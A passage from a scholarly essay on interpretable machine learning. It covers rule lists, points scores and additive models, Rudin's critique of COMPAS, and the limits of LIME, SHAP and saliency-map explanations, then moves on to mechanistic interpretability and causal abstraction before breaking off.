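Tests can miss errors in groups of patients whom nobody thought to check separately. A readable model is simple enough for people to inspect directly, so they can look for such errors before anyone relies on it, as the Pittsburgh team did with the asthma rule. But inspection helps only if the model is accurate enough for its task and readers don't draw conclusions from it that the data cannot support.

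### Three readable forms

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a user tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a list for predicting whether a person in Broward County, Florida, will face a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
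2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

If a man and a woman are both 19 and have no record, rule 1 gives the man a "yes", while the woman reaches rule 4 and gets a "no".

A computer program called CORELS wrote this list. It starts with a stock of possible conditions, about 122 in the main experiment, and looks for the list with the lowest value of

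share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the amount each rule adds to the total. At the value used in the main experiment, 0.005, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5 per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. There are nearly 1.8 million ways to arrange three of the 122 conditions in order. The program avoids trying every list by calculating the lowest total that any completion of an unfinished list could reach, and dropping the unfinished list if a finished one already has a lower total. When no unfinished lists remain, the program has proved that no list made from these conditions has a lower total on the training data than the best one it found.

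A points score adds up a few whole numbers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shows a five-line score for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. People get one point if they are 18 to 24 at release and one if they have at least two prior arrests, and they lose a point if they are 40 or older. The remaining lines also concern prior arrests. A table converts the total s into a risk, and its figures follow the formula

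risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores one point, which corresponds to a risk of 50 per cent, while a 45-year-old with none scores −1, a risk of 11.9 per cent. Doctors have devised hundreds of scores like this by hand, but the work is slow. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before he turned to a program that searches for the best points.

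An additive model replaces the points with curves, one for each feature, and adds up their heights. In an invented example, a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age and body temperature:

log-odds = −3 + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature)

Suppose f₁ is 0 at age 60 and 1.2 at 80, and f₂ is 0 at 37°C and 0.8 at 35°C. An 80-year-old with a temperature of 35°C has log-odds of −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1, or a risk of 1 / (1 + e), which is 27 per cent. The temperature curve can also rise again for fevers, whereas with a single weight the predicted risk could only rise or only fall as temperature increases.

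These models ignore interactions between features, as *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) explains, so people can plot and read each curve separately. In the example, a low temperature adds 0.8 to the log-odds at every age. If a low temperature were dangerous only for old people, the model could not represent this. Some additive models therefore include terms for pairs of features, which a reader can still inspect as a grid.

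### Rudin's recommendation

Rudin argues that decisions that deeply affect people's lives should use models people can read. The usual alternative is to keep an opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which she thinks can never match the model exactly. She draws her other reasons largely from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

A judge often has information that the model doesn't use, such as that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, but its formula is secret, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about the omission. They may therefore fail to adjust for it. The rule list leaves out seriousness too, but anyone who reads it can see that.

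COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each one has an independent 1 per cent chance of being entered wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 per cent. With three pieces of information, it is 3 per cent. But Angelino and colleagues report that, in serious criminal cases, people have miscalculated even a fully public score with nine factors.

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the model fixes the secrecy without making it less accurate, but complexity needs a different remedy. COMPAS seems to be mainly a case of secrecy. Experts designed it without machine learning, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company released it. The company has little reason to do so, because it profits from the secrecy while defendants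 suffer the consequences of wrong scores.

Rudin considers a rule that would forbid organisations from using a black box for certain decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require them to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, describes a stricter version, in which organisations must prove that no readable model has similar accuracy.

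It is hard to see how anyone could prove that no interpretable model performs as well. CORELS can certify that no better rule list can be built from a given set of conditions, but this does not cover points-based scores, additive models or rule lists built from other conditions. Rudin also denies that interpretability has a single definition, so nobody could list every model to rule out. The stricter rule would come close to a ban, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that organisations would then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions. The reporting rule seems more workable, because a developer can meet it by running an experiment.

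### A short rule list against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues ran such an experiment on the records of 6,907 people whom Broward County officials had assessed with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. Within two years, 46 per cent faced a new charge. The program learned its rules from nine-tenths of the records and made predictions for the remaining tenth. The researchers did this ten times, with a different tenth each time. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge.

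The rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. More complicated machine-learning methods, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, did no better than the rule lists. The secrecy and the 130 pieces of information therefore seem to have added no accuracy, at least for yes-or-no predictions. Reducing a ten-point score to yes or no discards some information, so COMPAS might do better if the two were compared on how well they rank people by risk.

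Neither is accurate enough to inspire much confidence. Predicting "no" for everybody would be right 54 per cent of the time, and the rule lists are still wrong about one person in three.

Both methods also wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black people than for white people. None of the rule lists used race, even when the program could choose it. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from age and criminal history, since Black people in these records tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people. Critics can see that the list uses age and criminal history, but reading it does not settle whether using them is fair.

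### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin offers a general reason to expect results like this. She calls the set of models that come close to the best achievable accuracy on some data the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of model f and L* the lowest error anyone has achieved, the set contains every f with

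L(f) ≤ L* + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that people will tolerate. Data are finite, so many different models can fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains models that a simpler function can approximate, and some of those simple functions will belong to the set too.

The Florida records show how little data may do to separate the candidates. If a model's true accuracy is 66.5 per cent, its measured accuracy on 6,907 people has a standard error of

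√(0.665 × 0.335 / 6,907) ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the rule lists and COMPAS.

Rudin presents this as a hypothesis, and it is more plausible for some tasks than for others. Nobody can predict new charges well from these records, so a crude rule can come close to the best possible accuracy. In other tasks, such as recognising an animal in a photograph, the inputs nearly determine the answer. The best models then make few errors, and there is less reason to think a short list of rules could match them.

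### When readability costs accuracy

Rudin's claim that a model can be readable without being less accurate is mainly about tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or debt. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. Readable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one, an additive model, won a prize.

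Reading a model can also make the next version more accurate. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. But seeing what the models had learned helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

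Recent comparisons support her claim only in part. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables of real data. They compared these methods only with each other, so their results cannot show whether an opaque model would have done better. For predicting quantities, a type of additive model and a method that searches for short formulas did best. For yes-or-no predictions, no method led consistently, and a table's properties did not predict which method would work best on it. So if a developer tries one readable method and it is inaccurate, that is little evidence that readability is the cause. Billa and colleagues also cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues, which was mostly limited to additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

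*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination. Suppose three drugs are harmless alone or in pairs but dangerous when a patient takes all three. A model with one curve per drug cannot represent this, even with added terms for pairs.

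According to the same paper, methods that combine many decision trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data, and they are much more accurate than a single tree but harder to interpret. An additive model that matches a neural network may therefore still be less accurate than the best opaque model.

The drawback of readable models is clearest for images and text. A pixel has no fixed meaning, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing how its brightness affects the output. Grote notes that the first systems to match medical experts at diagnosis from images were all deep neural networks, which also far surpass other methods on standard language tasks. He thinks regression models and decision trees are unlikely to replace them for these tasks.

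For images, Rudin proposes building a readable step into the network. A bird classifier that she and her colleagues developed compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A user can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and a user may not be able to tell why it treats two throats as alike.

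### What a weight does not show

A reader who sees that prior offences raise the predicted risk may conclude that a criminal record causes people to reoffend. The model doesn't support this. Suppose, in an invented case, that heavy policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests both before and after a person's assessment. Let Z be the intensity of policing, X the number of earlier arrests and Y the number of later ones, each measured from its average:

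X = Z + U

Y = Z + V

If Z and U are independent and have the same variance, and V is independent of both, the best linear prediction of Y from X is 0.5X. That weight is correct for forecasting, but if a court erased one earlier arrest from everyone's record, each prediction would fall by 0.5 and the number of later arrests would stay the same.

A weight can also hide a real effect. Suppose a prison assigns people by lottery to a training programme that helps them find work. T is 1 for those who attend and 0 for the rest, W is the number of weeks they work in the first year after release, and D is the number of days they spend in jail in the second:

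W = 20 + 10T + U

D = 60 − W + V

U and V are independent and average zero. People who attend work ten more weeks and spend ten fewer days in jail on average. A model fitted to both T and W is

D̂ = 60 − W + 0 × T

Attendance has a weight of zero in this model because the programme works entirely by getting people into jobs, which W already accounts for. An official who saw the zero might cancel the programme. A model fitted to T alone, D̂ = 40 − 10T, shows the full effect. But it is less accurate, so a developer looking for the best forecast would choose the model that includes W, even though it doesn't show the programme's benefit.

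Developers of readable models often say that people cannot use them to make policy, as Angelino and colleagues do when they describe their rule lists as "predictive only". London worries that a clear form encourages people to do so anyway. For example, someone could easily turn the rule "more than three prior offences" into a plan to keep people below four, although the records do not show what such a plan would achieve. An opaque model offers no rule to misuse in this way. However, readers can see which inputs are missing from a readable model, and this can warn them against some uses.

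### Which of the equally good models?

If many models are almost equally accurate, the one a developer chooses may not show what drives the outcome. Suppose two blood tests measure almost the same thing. The first result, X₁, affects an outcome Y, which equals X₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. The second, X₂, has no effect on Y and differs from X₁ only by a random error with a variance of 0.01.

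| Model | Mean squared error | What the weight on X₂ suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = X₁ | 1.00 | It does not matter |
| Ŷ = X₂ | 1.01 | It raises Y |
| Ŷ = 3X₁ − 2X₂ | 1.04 | It lowers Y |

With a couple of hundred patients, a developer could easily fail to tell these models apart by accuracy. All three are readable, but only one describes how the outcome comes about. Additive models have the same problem. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that those with similar accuracy can have very different curves.

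The choice also affects individuals. In about seven of the ten rounds of the Florida experiment, CORELS produced a three-rule list that predicts no new charge for a 24-year-old with two prior offences. In the other three, it added a rule that predicts a new charge for her. The rounds differed only in which tenth of the records was left out of training. The 24-year-old could learn which rule produced her prediction, but that rule might not have existed if the program had been trained on a slightly different set of people.

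Rudin regards this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. She accepts that a variable's importance in a purely predictive model does not reflect its causal effect. Her advice is reasonable for safety, since doctors can reject a model that treats asthma as protective. But if they choose a model because it agrees with their beliefs, that agreement is not evidence that the beliefs are correct.

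### Grote's conditions for readable design

Grote defends interpretability by design for medicine, with conditions. He distinguishes a strong form, which uses only simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate form, which adds readable parts to a neural network. He doubts that the strong form is feasible for many medical tasks and is more hopeful about the moderate one.

He argues that hospitals have to judge whether a model will keep working with new patients and equipment, and that doctors have to know when to overrule it. Both are easier if people can see that the model relies on medically relevant features. He also suspects that opaque models owe some of their lead to fitting popular benchmarks too closely, and that a more constrained model may be more stable across hospitals. Developers could still use an opaque model to discover which patterns matter and then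 build a simpler one around them.

His main example is a network that Alina Barnett and colleagues built in 2021 to predict whether a lump on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, and the network learned typical edges from these. Training also penalized it for using irrelevant parts of the picture. It compares new images with the edges it learned, and a doctor can see which region it used and which earlier cases it matched.

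Radiologists achieved an AUC of 0.91 and the network about 0.84, which Grote describes as close. Some of this gap may be unrelated to readability, but Grote notes it is unclear how an unconstrained network would compare.

He wants researchers to make that comparison before anyone calls the approach superior. He also wants them to find out whether the design gives developers more control over the model, whether doctors make fewer diagnostic errors with it than with post hoc explanations, and how much computing it would take to cover many diseases. People who can inspect a model may still miss its faults, and he cites research suggesting that they miss some even in simple models. If readable designs do turn out to be less accurate, he thinks the choice will depend partly on values. He would rather have a model with stable, well-understood behaviour than one that performs very well under some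 conditions and fails badly under others.

Grote also finds the line between a readable network and an explained one blurry. He sees no obvious reason why a map of important regions should be more faithful when developers build it into a network's last layers than when they add it on top. He also questions whether comparison with typical cases would work for diseases that medicine understands poorly. The mammogram network depended on radiologists who knew which edges to mark.

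## Do explanations produced after the fact show what the model did?

Developers who keep an opaque model, perhaps because no readable one is accurate enough, can still use post hoc explanations. Methods for producing these have multiplied since 2017. The main methods calculate different things, and people often mistake the results for answers to other questions.

### LIME fits a simple model nearby

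LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one output at a time. The philosopher Will Fleisher describes how it works in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). To explain why a model refused a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with different salaries, debts or credit scores, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation. With a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead and shows the user only the patches that mattered most.

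Write f for the model, g for the simple sum and π(x′) for how closely a copy x′ resembles the original. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) set it out in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features with a non-zero weight. The result is a local surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model near one case.

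Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in pictures. They found that it relied on snow in the background, which appeared with the wolves in its training pictures.

A surrogate also depends on which inputs count as nearby. Suppose a lender's model adds one point to an applicant's score for each £1,000 of income up to £30,000, and nothing after that. For an applicant who earns £32,000, a surrogate fitted to incomes within £1,000 of hers gives income a weight of zero. A surrogate fitted evenly to incomes from £22,000 to £42,000 gives it about 0.35 points per £1,000. Each is the best straight line for its range. The narrow one correctly shows that a small pay rise won't raise her score, but it doesn't show that a £5,000 pay cut would lower it by three points.

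### SHAP divides up the credit

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes the difference between an output and the model's average output and divides it among the features. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games with several players. Let g(T) be the distance between the average output and the output the model would be expected to give if only the features in the set T were known. A feature's contribution depends on which features are already in the set, so the Shapley value of feature i averages over all the possibilities:

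φᵢ = Σ [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out feature i. There are n features, |T| is the number in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out i. The credits always add up to the whole difference. Because n features form 2ⁿ sets, the software usually works from a sample of them.

The formula does not specify how to handle the features outside T. SHAP averages over values they might take, which can be done in two ways. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the case to be explained, both equal 2, so the output is 2, while the average output is 0.

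If only x₂ is known, one can estimate x₁ from it. Among cases with x₂ = 2, x₁ averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Alternatively, one can treat x₂ as if someone had set it to 2 by hand, which would leave x₁ at its usual average of 0.

| | Using what x₂ reveals about x₁ | As if set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither feature known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected output, only x₁ known | 2 | 2 |
| Expected output, only x₂ known | 1.6 | 0 |
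| Output, both known | 2 | 2 |
| Credit to x₁ | 1.2 | 2 |
| Credit to x₂ | 0.8 | 0 |

With two features, a credit is the average of what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. In the left-hand column this gives

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2

φ₂ = ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8

The left-hand column gives x₂ two-fifths of the credit for an output that the model calculated without it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace this result to a confusion between association and intervention. Observing that x₂ is 2 provides evidence about x₁, as a low barometer reading provides evidence of a storm, but setting x₂ to 2 changes nothing else. The right-hand column shows what each input did to the output, because that is a question about interventions.

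Lundberg and Lee's theory used the left-hand method, but it is difficult to compute, so their software approximated it with the right-hand one, which averages as if features were set by hand. Janzing and colleagues argue that users needed the approximation all along, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" it. They also ran simulations with linear models, where a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from its mean, and found that the right-hand method came closer to these known contributions. This result is unsurprising because that definition of a contribution already assumes that one feature changes while the others stay fixed, so it supports their case less than the conceptual argument does.

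The left-hand credits can still help answer a different question, such as one a regulator might ask about whether knowing an applicant's race would help someone guess her score, even if the model never receives race as an input. The answer depends on patterns among applicants as well as on the model.

Even the right-hand credits describe only the model. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the numbers someone enters into a program. Those numbers cause the program's output, regardless of what the real features cause. The earlier formula for lung damage was 0.2 times smoking plus 0.8 times coughing, so a patient one unit above average on both gets credits of 0.2 for smoking and 0.8 for coughing. These credits describe the formula correctly, but in that example smoking damages the lungs and coughing does not. Researchers are still working on how to include outside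 causal knowledge in these credits, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires such knowledge.

Averaging as if features were set by hand also has a drawback, because it combines values that rarely occur together, such as x₂ = 2 with x₁ = −2. This does no harm if the model does not use x₂, but a complicated model may give strange predictions for cases unlike any in its training data, and the credits will then partly reflect those predictions.

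### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S is the network's score for a label such as "bird", the map shows ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes slightly.

Gradients miss influences that have levelled off. In the loan example, the gradient for income at £32,000 is zero, although income contributes 30 points to the score. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

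(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline income of zero, the slope is one point per £1,000 for the first 30/32 of the path and zero afterwards, so income gets 32 × 30/32 = 30 points of credit. The two answers are consistent because the gradient measures the effect of a small change from the applicant's current income, while the integrated gradient covers the whole change from the baseline.

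Other methods are meant to make the maps cleaner. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer, which gives a coarser map of regions.

### Would the map change if the model did?

Saliency maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced.

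The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, and a version of GradCAM combined with it, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. In the integrated gradients map, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately.

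In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Such a network can only guess on new images, because it has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without training or a model.

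*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this verdict, reporting that the results of the weight test depend on the images. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it. The paper therefore uses tasks with several objects in each picture, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both highlighted the right object and passed the modified tests. The original failures still show that nobody should accept a map just because it looks right, but they do not prove that guided backpropagation is useless everywhere.

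Researchers still use the test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier designed to produce its own maps, and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. However, the test is easy to pass, since even a method that used the network's weights to generate random noise would produce different noise when the weights changed.

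### Manipulation and disagreement

These tests assume an honest developer. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest one can build a classifier that decides purely by race or sex while LIME and SHAP produce innocuous explanations for it. They used records of criminal defendants, American communities and German borrowers. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence that draws on both LIME and SHAP. The classifier's decisions about real people remain biased, so regulators could also expose it without an explanation method, by comparing those decisions between groups.

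Even honest developers get different explanations of the same output from different methods. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of the data scientists said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. The paper calls for measures that would help data scientists tell a reliable explanation from an unreliable one.

Some disagreements between methods are harmless. For the applicant who earns £32,000, a gradient of zero and an integrated gradient of 30 are both correct. A user needs to know what each method calculates to choose the one that fits her question, and she can't learn that from a ranking labelled "importance".

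*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the aims of training, so that developers can decide how much agreement they want. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but Schuster and Boge warn that several methods can agree and all be wrong. They add that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare the methods with.

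### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, avoid that difficulty by asking how the output changes when one feature changes a little, which anyone can check. A borrower might ask whether a higher income would raise her score, or a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray changes its network's output.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear, in the theorem's sense, if a feature that does not interact with the others gets the same credit as it would alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which many people regard as a reason to prefer them.

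To see the problem, suppose a model uses only income, its average score is 50, and an applicant scores 70. Completeness requires that income get a credit of +20. But around her income, the score could either rise or fall as income increases. Either kind of model can give her a 70, as long as its scores for people with very different incomes bring the average to 50. The credit correctly measures how far she is above average, but it doesn't show whether a pay rise would raise or lower her score.

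The theorem makes this general. Suppose someone uses the credits to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour, such as rising with income near this applicant. Call the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly finding it absent the specificity, each for the least favourable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin without looking at the model would give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The result holds only if the average includes some cases outside the neighbourhood in question and the type of model can join straight segments with different slopes, as ordinary neural networks can. It does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

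A theorem about the least favourable model may not matter for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this concern with a proof and an experiment. They prove that, for one family of very simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, between a quarter and half of the time the credit has the opposite sign to the slope. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and checked the explanations of 20 test cases per network against what happened when they changed the features.

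SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they rely on the model's behavior near the case being explained, but they also failed on some tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are the weakest evidence against these methods, because the experiments tested single pixels, whereas people usually read saliency maps to learn about regions.

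Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a trial's estimate of survival. That conclusion is not justified, because effects that cancel out can also produce a Shapley value near zero.

They propose testing the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that, for ten pixels where a watermark might appear and a model whose output cannot change too sharply, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence at least 90 per cent of the time and never report one that was absent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works for checking a specific suspicion but not for searching a whole image.

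*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. Even one group of correlated features can prevent credits given to one feature at a time from representing these functions. The paper proposes giving credit to groups of features instead, and proves that this can succeed where individual credits fail.

### Explanation or rationalisation?

Better methods might overcome some of these failures, but another objection applies to any method that explains one model with a second, surrogate model. Rudin argues that a surrogate cannot be completely faithful to the original, because if it were, people could use the surrogate and discard the original, so it must be wrong about the original in some cases. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing about medical AI in 2021, say that such methods offer after-the-fact rationalisations and leave people with "ersatz understanding".

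Fleisher accepts that the surrogate calculates something different from the model and sometimes gives a different answer. The objection, in the strongest form he gives it, is that an explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding of the model, so post hoc explanations don't either. Fleisher denies that this conclusion follows.

He may be conceding too much. Many neural networks consist of straight pieces joined together, so close enough to most inputs the network is a weighted sum, and a surrogate fitted there can match it exactly. The network is still needed, because the next case may fall on a different piece. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest against a surrogate for the whole model. But the region of exact agreement may be too small to cover any change a borrower would care about, and over larger regions the surrogate must again trade faithfulness for simplicity.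 *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both simple and faithful takes more computation than is practical.

Fleisher's main reply is that scientists learn from models with the same two faults. For example, vampire bats share blood with other bats that have failed to feed. Biologists use a model to explain how this habit could evolve. It assumes that bats meet in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions are all false, but they remove complications that would hide the benefit of returning favours.

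Fleisher finds the same virtues in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple enough to work out on paper. Greying out part of a picture marks it as irrelevant, much as a physicist sets a negligible force to zero. By concentrating on small changes, LIME separates the influences a borrower could act on from the many others in the network. Fleisher does not claim that these virtues guarantee success, because a simple model can still be wrong. He thinks people should judge an explanation as they judge a scientific model, by whether it fits the evidence and predicts well. He admits that disagreement and manipulation give reason to doubt many current uses.

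This seems to answer the claim that no surrogate could ever explain a model. Whether a particular surrogate explains its model depends on which parts of it are false. Under Strevens's test for idealisations, a falsehood is harmless if it concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome. The wolf explanation passes if replacing the snow changes the label and altering the greyed-out animal does not. The credit of 0.8 for x₂ fails as an account of what the model used, because changing x₂ does not change the output.

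A surrogate can agree with the model for nearly every patient and still misrepresent how the model works. Suppose 5 per cent of pneumonia patients have asthma, and a surrogate ignores asthma but matches the model exactly for everyone without it. The surrogate agrees with the model for at least 95 per cent of patients, but it omits the one rule that the doctors needed to see. Similarly, if two blood tests nearly always give the same result, a surrogate fitted to ordinary patients may rely on the test that the model ignores. Only a case in which the two results differ would reveal this.

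Physicists know roughly when the simple gas law breaks down and have a more accurate equation to check it against, but someone reading a LIME explanation usually does not know how far from her own case it holds. However, a developer can run the network again on any input she likes, whereas a biologist cannot rerun the evolution of bats. If a rough explanation leads her to suspect that a classifier relies on snow, that is reason enough to test it on pictures without snow.

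Fleisher holds that a lender owes a refused borrower the true reason for its decision, and fails her if it names her income when something else was responsible. She can't run the lender's model to check, and the lender may benefit from giving her one explanation rather than another.

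## Does tracing a network's internal causes explain its outputs?

Most post hoc explanations relate a model's inputs to its output and show little of what happens in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by changing a network's internal parts while it runs, watching how the output changes, and inferring which parts produced the original output. Because they can set any internal value, they can carry out the kind of intervention that Woodward's account of explanation requires. They also look for parts and their activities, as the new mechanists do.

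### Swapping values inside a network

Each unit in a network computes a number, its activation, and passes it on. To make sense of the activations, researchers look for a simple algorithm that describes how the network does a task. They then have to check that the network works that way and doesn't merely give the same answers as the algorithm.

Causal abstraction checks whether an algorithm explains a network, in the sense that matching interventions on both give matching outputs. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with first applying the idea to AI models. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it as the theoretical foundation of the field and restate about ten existing methods in its terms.

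Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a + b + c. Researchers suspect that it first adds a and b, stores the subtotal in certain units, and then adds c. They run it on (4, 5, 7) and record the activations of those units. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6, but replace the units' activations with the recorded ones. If the units store a + b, the subtotal becomes 9, the network adds 3, and the output is 12, whereas other hypotheses about the units predict other outputs.

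| What the units store | Inserted value | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | – | 6 |

Researchers have to choose the second input with care. If they had used (4, 5, 6), the first two hypotheses would both have predicted 12, and the test could not have told them apart. They therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network does what the algorithm predicts:

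accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, v ← v(x′))]

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, x is the input being run, and x′ is the input that values are copied from. h is the activations of the chosen units, and v is the variable in the algorithm that those units are supposed to store. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose one unit holds h₁ = (a + b) + c, another holds h₂ = (a + b) − c, and the output is h₁. Neither unit stores a + b, but half their sum equals a + b, and half their difference equals c. Researchers can test the hypothesis that the network computes a + b and then adds c by replacing the subtotal a + b with its value from another run. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 6 and 0. To change the subtotal from 3 to 9 and keep c at 3, researchers set the units to 12 and 6. The network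 then outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. If they had copied only h₁ from the other run, where c is 7, the output would have been 16, and they would have wrongly rejected the hypothesis.

An alignment map is the rule that converts activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The map in this example is linear because it uses only weighted sums. For larger networks, a computer finds the map by adjusting it until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

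No simple algorithm is likely to match a large language model exactly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on such models as a search for approximate causal abstraction, in which the match can be imperfect.

### Attribution graphs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its units are hard to label because most respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to address this, used by a team at the AI company Anthropic. They train a second network to reproduce what the model's units contribute, using a large stock of "features". The training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of many features at once, so only about a hundred are active for each token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

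Replacing the units with the features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original predicted easily or wrongly. To study a single prompt, the team adds corrections that make the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature adds to the activity of other features and to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes.

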